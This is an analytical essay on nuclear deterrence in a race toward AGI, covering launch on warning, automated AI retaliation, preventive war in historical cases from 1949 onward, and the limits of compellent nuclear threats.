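If China did not have time to hide its missiles, it could prepare to launch them on warning, before incoming warheads hit them. This would protect missiles in silos without new construction, but a false alarm could start a war. In November 1979, a training scenario on American warning computers looked like a massive Soviet attack. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars and found that they had detected nothing. A state with less time, or with newer sensors it did not yet understand, might not be able to make that check.

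Launch on warning may also fail against a prepared attacker. Pimpale writes in AI Frontiers that a submarine missile on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes. If China's satellites took four minutes to get an alert to a command center, its leaders would have six minutes to decide and fire. Pimpale thinks they would need more than 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. He therefore considers launch on warning the easiest obstacle for an attacker to overcome, and the one that least requires AI.

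China might respond by allowing even less time to check warnings. Pimpale points out that this stops making sense once the risk of accidental war exceeds the risk of being disarmed. Suppose a state has a 1 percent chance each year of suffering a disarming attack. A warning system that halves this chance but adds a 0.3 percent chance of accidental war reduces the total risk to 0.8 percent. A hair-trigger system that cuts the chance of attack to 0.4 percent but raises the chance of an accident to 1 percent brings the total to 1.4 percent, which is worse than having no system.

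An attacker might also kill the leaders who could order a launch. Pimpale guesses that this would delay retaliation by about ten minutes while authority passed to someone else, enough time to destroy many silos. Killing the leaders would also leave nobody with clear authority to surrender. A state can reduce the delay by authorizing officers in advance to fire, as Dwight Eisenhower did for some American commanders in case they could not reach the president.

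Every additional person with the authority to launch nuclear weapons could misuse it or make a mistake. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. If 50 commanders could each launch on their own, and each had a 0.1 percent chance of doing so wrongly in a crisis, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 5 percent.

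Pimpale also considers "salted" bombs, which produce extra radioactive fallout. A lagging state could build them quickly and explode them on its own territory, where its rival's missile defense could not stop them. But most of the fallout would land nearby and kill the state's own people, and the United States and China are far enough apart that each could prepare for the fallout that reached it. To deter its rival, the state would also have to announce the bombs, and the rival could then try to destroy them before they were used. They look like a last resort for a government that no longer has time to protect its missiles.

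### Automated retaliation

A state could go further and hand the decision to fire to a computer. The threat would be more credible if its enemy believed that no human could stop the launch out of fear of the consequences.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people in Britain would find such a threat more convincing. In its scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if it attacks Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack.

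Schwartz and Horowitz first surveyed 800 members of the public, giving each person one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the others did, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. Automation did not make them significantly more hostile to Russia or more supportive of military spending, so the threat provoked less political backlash than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected.

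A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording. Respondents again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down was too small to be statistically significant.

Schwartz and Horowitz then showed both versions, in random order, to 117 members of Parliament. The legislators were nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators were less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, or thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down.

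This is decent evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat somewhat more effective. But the threat in the scenario was meant to protect a conquest, so the scenario did not test whether automatic retaliation would deter a disarming strike. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government might be unable to establish. A state has a reason to bluff about such a system, because a bluff could frighten its enemies without risking an accident.

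Schwartz and Horowitz raise the possibility that automation could make threats of nuclear retaliation for a conventional attack or a major cyberattack more credible. A state worried about its data centers might find this tempting, but an automatic system would have to distinguish sabotage from an ordinary fire, and an error could start a nuclear war over an accident.

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. He contrasts American caution with Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo, and thinks North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting than states with secure forces. Authoritarian leaders might have an additional motive, since automation would make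 them less dependent on officers who could refuse an order or join a coup.

Horowitz's argument is a prediction, and he says there is not yet enough evidence to test it. If he is right, a leading state that made its rival's missiles easier to find would also make the rival more likely to automate them. The leading state would then be exposed to errors in the rival's software. He expects the danger to be greatest when a system seems good enough to deploy but still has serious faults. That could easily happen if a frightened government had only a year or two to act.

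Existing restraints on the use of AI in nuclear decisions are modest. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an American defense law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for these decisions. China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control, but Russia has made no such promise. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding treaty, though they admit it might be impossible to verify. They think nuclear states can best protect themselves against automated threats by strengthening their own second-strike forces.

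### Time to repair and time to attack

A preventive attack is most tempting to a lagging state when the delay between AGI and fielded weapons is long enough to organize the attack but too short to repair its deterrent. The state could not attack in time if AGI disarmed it overnight, and would have no need to hurry if the new weapons took thirty years to build.

Suppose the leading state needs five years to field its weapons and the lagging state needs two to repair its deterrent. The lagging state can wait three years before starting repairs, and it may learn in that time that the weapons do not work. In the earlier case, where the deterrent fails in two years and repairs take four, the lagging state will be exposed for two years even if it starts at once. In both cases, it knows it is losing the race while its deterrent can still protect it if it attacks.

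Waiting also gives the lagging state better information, though it may make an attack less effective. Suppose an attack would cause the state an expected loss of 15 and prevent a loss of 40 if the rival can build the new weapons, which has a 50 percent chance. Attacking now is worth 20 − 15 = 5. If the state waits a year, it will know whether the rival can build the weapons and can attack only if so. If an attack would then prevent a loss of 30, waiting is worth half of 30 − 15, or 7.5, so the state should wait. If an attack would then prevent a loss of only 20, waiting is worth 2.5, and attacking now looks better. Slow weapons production favors waiting because an attack a year later would still come in time.

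The best targets would also change. Pimpale thinks bombing data centers would do little once the rival had trained its AI, because running an existing model takes relatively little computing power. That is probably too strong, because a state using huge numbers of AI engineers to design weapons would need a lot of computing power, although it could move some of the work to surviving data centers. Later, the lagging state could attack rocket factories, launch sites or the first satellites instead. A rival that needed to put 100,000 interceptors in orbit would depend on a few launch sites for years. But by then the lagging state would be attacking an advanced military program, and its rival might already have some of the new weapons.

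The two states could also use the time to negotiate. Pimpale expects the leading state to demand terms based on its future strength, so the deal would look unfair to a rival that was only slightly behind. He thinks the rival should accept anyway because the terms would get worse each year. To make its promises believable, the leading state could deposit recent missile designs or AI models with a third party, which would release them to the rival if the leading state broke the agreement. This would partly solve the commitment problem, because the leading state would lose some of its advantage by breaking its promises. But a rival that thought it could repair its deterrent within two years would have little reason to accept harsh terms.

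## What nuclear powers did when they expected to lose their deterrent or their lead

At least four times since 1949, leaders of a nuclear power feared losing their lead, or their ability to retaliate, to a rival that already had nuclear weapons. They could attack the rival, repair their own position or negotiate, and none of them attacked. This is reassuring about AI only if their reasons for holding back would still apply.

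### The United States, 1949–1955

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. The American lead was still large in June 1950, when the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union had a handful of bombs and could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into harbors on merchant ships.

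American officials expected this lead to disappear within a few years. NSC-68, a secret policy review of April 1950, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do the United States serious damage. In a letter to the head of the Air Force that month, General George Kenney (1950) warned that the Soviet Union might have 300 by mid-1952. He admitted that the real number could be much lower, but thought planners could not gamble on that. Later estimates put the 1952 total at about 50.

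Some American officers wanted to attack before the lead was gone. The best known was General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College. In an earlier report on the bombing of Japan, he had argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force meant to eventually destroy America, so destroying that force would be self-defense. A government could make the same argument about a rival's AI program. In 1950 Anderson told a newspaper that he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. The Air Force removed him from his post.

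The dismissal is weaker evidence of what officials thought in private. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000), Anderson lost his job because he had publicly challenged official policy and terrified the American people. Just before Anderson's interview, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews had said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech, but Matthews stayed in office for almost another year.

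Doubt about winning was one reason for restraint. In May 1949 a committee of officers reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but thought it might unite the Soviet people instead of breaking their will. According to the historian David Holloway, the chiefs then assumed in their emergency war plan that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. NSC-68 added that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Harry Truman later rejected the idea of preventive war in his memoirs.

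The question of preventive war came up again after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. In a private memorandum to his secretary of state the next month, Dwight Eisenhower worried that an endless arms race would drive the United States to war or dictatorship. If so, he wrote, Americans might have to consider whether duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". Four months later he told Congress that "We will not be aggressors", according to a National Park Service history, a statement that gave no sign he had considered starting a war.

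In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the idea of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would violate the country's principles. That August, Eisenhower told reporters that preventive war had become impossible, because it would leave several cities in ruins.

In December the planners of the National Security Council (1954) drafted a policy that rejected "the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". Eisenhower approved the final version the following month. The planners rejected preventive war even though they expected the Soviet Union to be able to strike a crippling blow within about five years. They wrote that neither the United States nor its main allies would accept such a war. The draft also included a warning, not yet agreed, that Soviet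 leaders might start a war first if they thought America was bent on one. That autumn the Council had received a policy summary proposing instead that the United States put itself in a position to negotiate before both sides reached "mutual atomic plenty". Later in the decade, the Council's *Basic National Security Policy* repeated the rejection in almost the same words.

Fear of nuclear retaliation against American cities probably explains little of the United States' restraint in 1950 and much more of it by 1954. The documents are unusually good, since many are secret papers written for the people who had to decide. But the motives are hard to separate. America's allies objected partly because Soviet bombers and tanks could easily reach their cities, so even in 1950 the Soviet Union could retaliate against something Americans cared about.

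Two of these reasons would matter less in a contest over AI. An attacker that only wanted to delay a rival's AI program would not need to defeat the rival, so doubt about winning a long war might not deter the attacker. Sabotage would also offend the public less than dropping atomic bombs on 70 cities.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

By 1969, American intelligence thought China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was far stronger, but China was hostile and its arsenal was growing. After Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on the Ussuri River in March, Soviet leaders urgently had to consider whether to destroy that arsenal.

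The fullest account in English is Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010). In June 1969, Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. During the summer, Soviet officials asked several foreign communist parties how they would react to an attack. On 18 August, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a State Department official, and asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman said that the United States would be very concerned and would want to stay out.

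American leaders disagreed about what the question meant. Secretary of State William Rogers put the chance of an attack at well below fifty-fifty and thought Davydov was merely curious. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". The Nixon administration chose public neutrality, though Kissinger wanted to lean towards China. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Kissinger had threatened nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson finds no evidence for this in the American archives, and the planning papers recommend nothing more than raising the alert level of American nuclear forces if the Soviets used nuclear weapons.

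Historians also disagree about whether the Soviet leadership meant its nuclear threats. An essay from the Hoover Institution states flatly that Moscow was seriously considering a nuclear strike. Gerson finds no evidence of this and thinks the threats were meant to force China to negotiate. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, Burr's (2001) collection of declassified American documents, leaves open whether Davydov was trying to intimidate China, testing the reaction to a real plan, or both. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, wrote in his memoirs that the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good, and that a senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned against it. Gerson's reading fits the evidence best, but the Soviet records are too incomplete to rule out a serious plan.

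China's few nuclear weapons probably contributed only a little to Soviet restraint. Most Soviet military specialists did not expect any to survive a first strike. They were much more afraid of the Chinese army, which could have threatened Vladivostok and cut the Trans-Siberian Railway. Chinese leaders thought the same way. Mao Zedong had said in 1968 that China could not really count as a nuclear country, and in 1969 China threatened to answer a nuclear attack with a long conventional war. American intelligence thought a conventional air strike on China's nuclear sites would be the most attractive Soviet option but could still start such a war. It added that Soviet leaders could not be entirely confident of destroying every Chinese weapon.

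China is a second case, because its leaders spent that autumn expecting to be disarmed. They could have done almost no damage to the Soviet Union by attacking, so their restraint means little. They responded to the threat by dispersing aircraft, digging shelters, leaving Beijing and agreeing to the border talks they had been avoiding.

They also made serious mistakes. They expected an attack when the Soviet premier visited on 11 September and again on China's national day, 1 October. When nothing happened, they took this as a sign that the attack was still coming. On 18 October the defense minister, Lin Biao, put the nuclear forces on alert without asking Mao. His order covered a type of missile not yet in service. Gerson points out that Soviet intelligence could have mistaken the alert for preparations to launch, which would have given Moscow a reason to strike first.

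### The Soviet Union, 1981–1987

The closest parallel to a state that fears losing its deterrent to AI is the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. It had thousands of long-range warheads, but its leaders saw several American programs that seemed designed to make those warheads useless. New missiles would be accurate enough to destroy silos. The Pershing II, which NATO had decided in 1979 to station in West Germany, could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. The US Navy was already tracking many Soviet submarines. In March 1983, Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for a missile shield. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, said it was an attempt to disarm his country.

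The fear had some basis. Pimpale describes a secret American study from 1983 which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. However, the United States deployed only 50 MX missiles with ten warheads each, far too few to destroy the silos on their own, and nobody ever built the shield.

In 1981, while he was still head of the KGB, Andropov had started a program called RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Soviet intelligence officers abroad had to look for signs that the West was preparing one, such as lights burning late in ministries or unusual drives for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, said that his colleagues did not believe the alarming signs they reported, but sent them because headquarters had asked for them. Soviet leaders therefore received reports that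 seemed to confirm the fears that had led them to set up the program.

The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in a 1990 report that the government released in 2015. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe with a score of 60 and in serious danger at 40, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. According to the report, the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of dropping below 40.

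The claim that a computer's estimate of Soviet decline would have triggered an automatic attack seems to rest on very few informants, and no published Soviet document confirms it. If the claim were true, the Soviet Union came within five points of starting a preventive war. But even if intelligence officers had such a rule, the Politburo would have had to decide whether to follow it. The existence of the model is easier to believe than the automatic attack, and the model alone is worrying. A government that tried to reduce its position in an AI race to one number could make the same mistake.

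The most disputed episode took place in November 1983, six weeks after Stanislav Petrov's false alarm. In an exercise called Able Archer, NATO staffs practiced ordering the use of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and crews loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. The advisory board thought his advice was fortunate, and concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

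Others think the danger was much smaller. A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not expect war soon and were using talk of it as propaganda. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argued that the Soviets followed Able Archer closely enough to know it was an exercise, and that RYaN was not yet a working system. The alert of some aircraft is well documented. Historians still lack the records that could settle whether anyone in the Kremlin believed an attack was coming, but in either case the danger was preemption, not preventive war.

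Meanwhile, Soviet leaders were repairing their deterrent. They moved missile submarines closer to the American coast and put more shorter-range missiles in Eastern Europe. In 1985 they began deploying a new intercontinental missile carried on trucks. Soviet scientists argued that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a shield for much less than the shield would cost. Using a Soviet defense official's papers, Pavel Podvig found that the arms industry at first used SDI to justify requests for large missile-defense projects of its own. By about 1987, officials had accepted that cheap countermeasures would be enough.

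They also negotiated. The Soviet Union walked out of talks when the first Pershings arrived in 1983, but returned in 1985. At Reykjavik in 1986, its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered deep cuts if Reagan would keep SDI in the laboratory, and Reagan refused. The next year Gorbachev dropped that condition, and the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated the Pershing II, one of the weapons the Soviet Union feared most, along with every other ground-launched missile of similar range. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

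No published document shows Soviet leaders seriously considering a preventive attack in these years. An attack would have been suicidal, since American submarines would have survived it, and they had no need to hurry because a working shield was at least a decade away. But personality also mattered, and Soviet policy might have been different if Andropov, who was old, ill and suspicious, had stayed in power and the shield had worked.

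### Russia after 2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had kept American and Soviet missile defenses too small to threaten either side's deterrent. In December 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave it. Vladimir Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. When the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia could then counter American defenses cheaply by keeping multiple warheads on missiles it already had.

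Russian officials became more worried as the United States built interceptors in Alaska and planned sites in Romania and Poland. In 2012 the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Makarov, said that Russia might destroy the European sites preemptively if the situation got worse. This was the clearest public threat in these cases to attack a new technology before it could weaken a deterrent. But the United States opened both sites, and Russia did not attack either.

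In a speech in March 2018, Putin presented several new weapons as his answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty: the Sarmat missile, the Poseidon torpedo, the Burevestnik cruise missile and a hypersonic glider called Avangard. Avangard grew out of Soviet research that began as a response to the Strategic Defense Initiative. It entered service at the end of 2019, more than 17 years after the treaty ended.

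Russia could wait because the American missile defense system was far too small to stop Russia's hundreds of missiles. It never came close to losing its deterrent, so the case mostly shows how a state behaves when it fears a distant loss. The evidence is also thinner than for the earlier cases, because historians cannot see the Kremlin's private deliberations. Putin also had reasons to exaggerate the American threat, since it helped justify weapons he may have wanted anyway.

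### What four cases without an attack can show

*Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither theories nor histories have fully explained some of the most important choices American leaders made about nuclear weapons. Gavin observes in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (2019) that good historians distrust general lessons, which frustrates policymakers who want them. Historians have far fewer documents on Soviet, Chinese and Russian choices.

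Four cases are also too few to give a reliable probability. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), if it has happened *s* times in *n* trials. With no attacks in four cases, the rule gives 1/6, or 17 percent, for the fifth. If each of the 77 years since 1949 counts as a trial instead, it gives 1.3 percent a year, and nobody can say which way of counting is right.

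The peaceful record is also subject to a selection effect, because an all-out nuclear war would leave few historians to report it. Suppose each of the four cases carried a 20 percent chance of such a war. In about 41 of 100 copies of the world, all four would pass without one, and historians there would find a perfect record of restraint. The episodes of October 1969 and November 1983 therefore deserve more weight than their peaceful endings suggest.

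None of the four states lost its ability to retaliate. The United States in the 1950s was losing a lead, and the Soviet Union in 1969 faced a weaker rival that might one day threaten it. In the two later cases, the threatened state had time to respond. The cases are good evidence that leaders prefer to repair their deterrent when they can, but almost none about what they would do if repair failed.

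| Who was afraid | First clear warning | When the danger was due | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Soviet test, 1949 | 1954–1959 | 5–10 years |
| China | Soviet soundings, August 1969 | October 1969 | Weeks |
| Soviet Union, of the Pershing II | NATO decision, 1979 | 1983 | 4 years |
| Soviet Union, of SDI | Reagan's speech, 1983 | 1990s or later | A decade or more |
| Russia | American withdrawal, announced 2001 | No fixed date | Decades |

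Pimpale estimates that a state with a large AI lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike, about as long as the Soviet Union had before the Pershings arrived. So AI would not necessarily shift the balance faster than has happened before. But the Soviet Union knew in 1979 which missiles were coming, how many there would be and where they would go. A state worried about a rival's AI might have no comparable information, and a sudden advance in cyberattack or satellite image analysis could leave it in China's position in 1969, with weeks to act and little reliable information. China's leaders avoided war but misread every sign they were given.

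An AI lead might also last longer. The American planners of 1954 expected to end up in mutual deterrence, which was unpleasant but survivable. Soviet leaders in the 1980s could hope that Congress would cut SDI's budget or that the next president would lose interest. A state that believed its rival's AGI would keep improving itself would have less reason to hope that the danger would pass. It might consider starting a war, as Eisenhower did in his memorandum when he faced the prospect of a contest without end.

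Armies also helped deter attack. In 1950 the United States feared that the Soviet army would invade Western Europe, and in 1969 the Soviet Union feared that the Chinese army would invade Siberia. China and the United States cannot invade each other because an ocean separates them. China could still attack American bases and allies in Asia, but it has no comparable targets closer to the American mainland. Restraint between the two would therefore depend more on nuclear weapons than it did in 1950 or 1969.

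## Nuclear threats by a lagging state to halt a rival's AGI program

A lagging state could demand that its rival halt work on AGI or face nuclear war. If the rival gave in, the lagging state would have stopped the program without attacking. Strategists call this compellence, which means using threats to make a rival stop or undo something, whereas deterrence uses threats to keep a rival from starting.

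### Who expects such threats

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that the United States will threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers if China comes close to superintelligence first, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin will make similar threats if the United States does. Oscar Delaney's IAPS study separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that such threats will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The other is that they should, because the safest path is for both countries to advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other.

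Some writers expect worse than sabotage. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that a state far behind might see no better option than to start a war while it could still retaliate. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* predicts that China will take extreme measures before an American superintelligence could disarm it, and calls for a worldwide halt instead. Goldstein and Salib expect nuclear states to adopt "high-risk strategies" to preserve their deterrents, but they do not describe an ultimatum to stop AI research. An ultimatum would fit all these arguments, since a state desperate enough to start a nuclear war has good reason to threaten one first.

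### Why the timing is difficult

A state can threaten nuclear war only while its weapons can reach their targets, so it would have to make the threat before its rival's AI weakened its deterrent. But an early threat is hard to believe, because few leaders would risk their cities over a danger that still looks distant.

Suppose American leaders value AGI at 50, and would give it up if defying a Chinese threat carried a larger expected loss than that.

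| | Now | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that China would carry out the threat | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Damage China could do | 1,000 | 800 | 100 |
| Expected loss from defying it | 20 | 80 | 30 |

In this invented example, the threat works only if China makes it two years from now. Today China does not seem desperate enough, and in four years it will be too weak. Chinese leaders would have to recognize the right moment without knowing any of these figures.

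### Why compellence is harder than deterrence

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling explained why it is usually harder to compel than to deter. A state that wants to deter can announce its threat and wait. Its rival complies by doing nothing, and can claim that it never meant to act. A state that wants to compel must set a deadline, and its rival has to give in publicly. In *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, Perkovich (2017) adds a psychological reason, that people take more risks to keep what they have than to gain something new. In an AI race, both sides might think they were protecting what they already had, the lagging state its security and the leading state its lead.

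The lagging state's demand would have to be clear. "Stop building AGI" would be too vague, because experts disagree about what counts as AGI. A limit on the computing power companies may use to train a model would be clearer, but it wouldn't cover progress from better methods. The deadline would have to give the rival's government enough time to restrain its companies, but not enough for those companies to finish building AGI.

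The lagging state would also need a way to check whether its rival had complied. In 1949, British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Modern War Institute analysts doubt that intelligence agencies will have anything comparable for a rival's AI. They also point out that some senior American officials doubted even the evidence from the filters.

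Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the United States secretly continues its AGI program after agreeing to stop. Chinese intelligence has a 70 percent chance of reporting suspicious signs if the program continues, and a 20 percent chance if it has stopped. After such a report, the chance that the United States is cheating is 28 percent. China would have to decide whether to start a nuclear war over a violation that probably had not happened.

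Finally, the lagging state would have to convince its rival that it would not ask for more. In the earlier example, the threat works in two years because the expected loss from defying it is 80, which is more than the 50 that AGI is worth. If American leaders thought that giving in would encourage further demands, perhaps over Taiwan, and that they would lose another 100 as a result, their total loss from giving in would be 150 and they would defy the threat. A halt would also leave the United States weaker than it could have become, so a Chinese promise of restraint would face the same commitment problem as an American one.

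### Sechser and Fuhrmann's study of compellent threats

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear weapons make a state's threats more effective. They used 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change and threatened force, and split these into 242 pairs of one challenger and one target. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not use force.

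Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, and those without them 32 percent. Nuclear challengers succeeded only 16 percent of the time against targets without nuclear weapons. When Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for other factors, such as conventional strength, the stakes and whether the challenger made a show of force, the predicted chance of success was 29 percent with nuclear weapons and 41 percent without them, but this difference was not statistically significant. Their data therefore suggest that nuclear weapons do not help challengers succeed, but do not show that they make success less likely.

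Sechser and Fuhrmann found little sign that choosing harder disputes explains why nuclear states do badly. About half of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues states usually care about most, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands.

The study is a limited guide to threats over AGI because most of the threats by nuclear states were not nuclear threats, and few of the targets had nuclear weapons. The target had them in only four of the roughly 40 failures that Sechser and Fuhrmann list, and in three of those four the Soviet Union was threatening China.

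### Kroenig's study of nuclear crises

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a more favorable conclusion about nuclear superiority. He took 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from the International Crisis Behavior dataset and divided them into 52 observations, each describing how one state fared against one rival. States with more warheads than their rivals were more likely to win, which fits his argument that a superior state can run more risk in a crisis.

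The two sides debated their methods on the blog Duck of Minerva. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) objected that Kroenig counted each confrontation twice, once as a victory and once as a defeat, and that he ignored alliances. They consider the 1961 Berlin crisis a Soviet victory over a superior United States, which should count against his theory. But Kroenig also compared the Soviet Union with Britain and France separately, as if the American arsenal did not protect them, which gave him four observations that supported it. When Sechser and Fuhrmann accounted for alliances, the effect of superiority disappeared.

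They also thought many of his cases had nothing to do with coercion. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. Kroenig counted this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although neither had demanded anything from the other.

Kroenig (2013) opened the debate by arguing that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data must be faulty because their results were "bizarre". Almost nothing in their main analysis predicted success, and some versions of it implied that weaker states make more effective threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that conventional strength and stakes failed to predict the winner in his study too, and that a weak state may resist a strong one to build a reputation for toughness. Their objections seem stronger than his because they identify specific errors in his coding, while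 he mostly infers errors from results he finds implausible.

Bell and Macdonald argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that studies disagree because nuclear crises work in different ways, so results depend on which cases a researcher includes. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalyzed Kroenig's data in *Survivability not Superiority* and found that having forces able to survive an attack mattered more than having a larger arsenal, though they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. If survivability does matter more, a lagging state would lose bargaining power as AI made its weapons easier to destroy.

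*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (Fanlo and Sukin, 2023) contains the most encouraging result for a state like China. Fanlo and Sukin found that superiority helps when two arsenals are similar in size but gives no advantage when one is far larger. A much weaker state usually gives way before a crisis begins, unless giving way would threaten its survival. A weak state that enters a crisis is therefore likely to accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

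### Ten nuclear threats since 1945

In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue that both sides drew conclusions from too many irrelevant cases. They counted only demands backed by an explicit or implied threat to use nuclear weapons. About 12 percent of the threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data and about 17 percent of Kroenig's observations met this standard. Downes and Glaser found ten such threats in all.

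| Date | Who threatened whom | Demand | Did the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
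| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorist groups | No |

A success here means only that the threat probably contributed to the outcome. Historians still debate how much Japan's surrender owed to the atomic bombs and how much to the Soviet invasion of Manchuria. Britain and France left Suez mainly because of American economic pressure.

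Three of the ten threats succeeded, which is more than nuclear skeptics might expect, but this record gives China little reason to expect success. In all three cases, the state making the threat had by far the larger arsenal, whereas China's is about a sixth the size of America's. The demand in August 1969 was also small, since China had only to return to negotiations, where it conceded nothing.

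Downes and Glaser distinguish crises in which the target expects a nuclear threat from those in which the threat surprises it. If the target expects the threat and presses on anyway, it has already taken the other side's arsenal into account, so the outcome depends on what each side does during the crisis to show how much it cares. A surprise threat forces the target to reconsider, and a large nuclear advantage should then help the state making the threat. The United States has had years of public warnings that AGI might alarm China, so an ultimatum might not surprise it much. Even if it did, China would have no nuclear advantage, so the surprise could only show that China cared more than American leaders had thought.

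### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is the best example of a nuclear threat reversing a shift in power. In 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. It began secretly installing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which would have reduced the American advantage quickly and cheaply.

On 22 October John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba under United Nations supervision. The United States blockaded Cuba, prepared to invade it and raised the alert level of its nuclear forces twice. Nikita Khrushchev was defiant at first, but within three days he decided that he could not keep the missiles there without a war. He offered to withdraw them if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. When no invasion came, he also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

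Kennedy gave the promise publicly and agreed to the missile trade in secret. The Soviet Union began dismantling its missiles on 28 October, and the United States removed the Jupiters the following spring. Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so the United States used aircraft and ships to count the Soviet missiles as they left.

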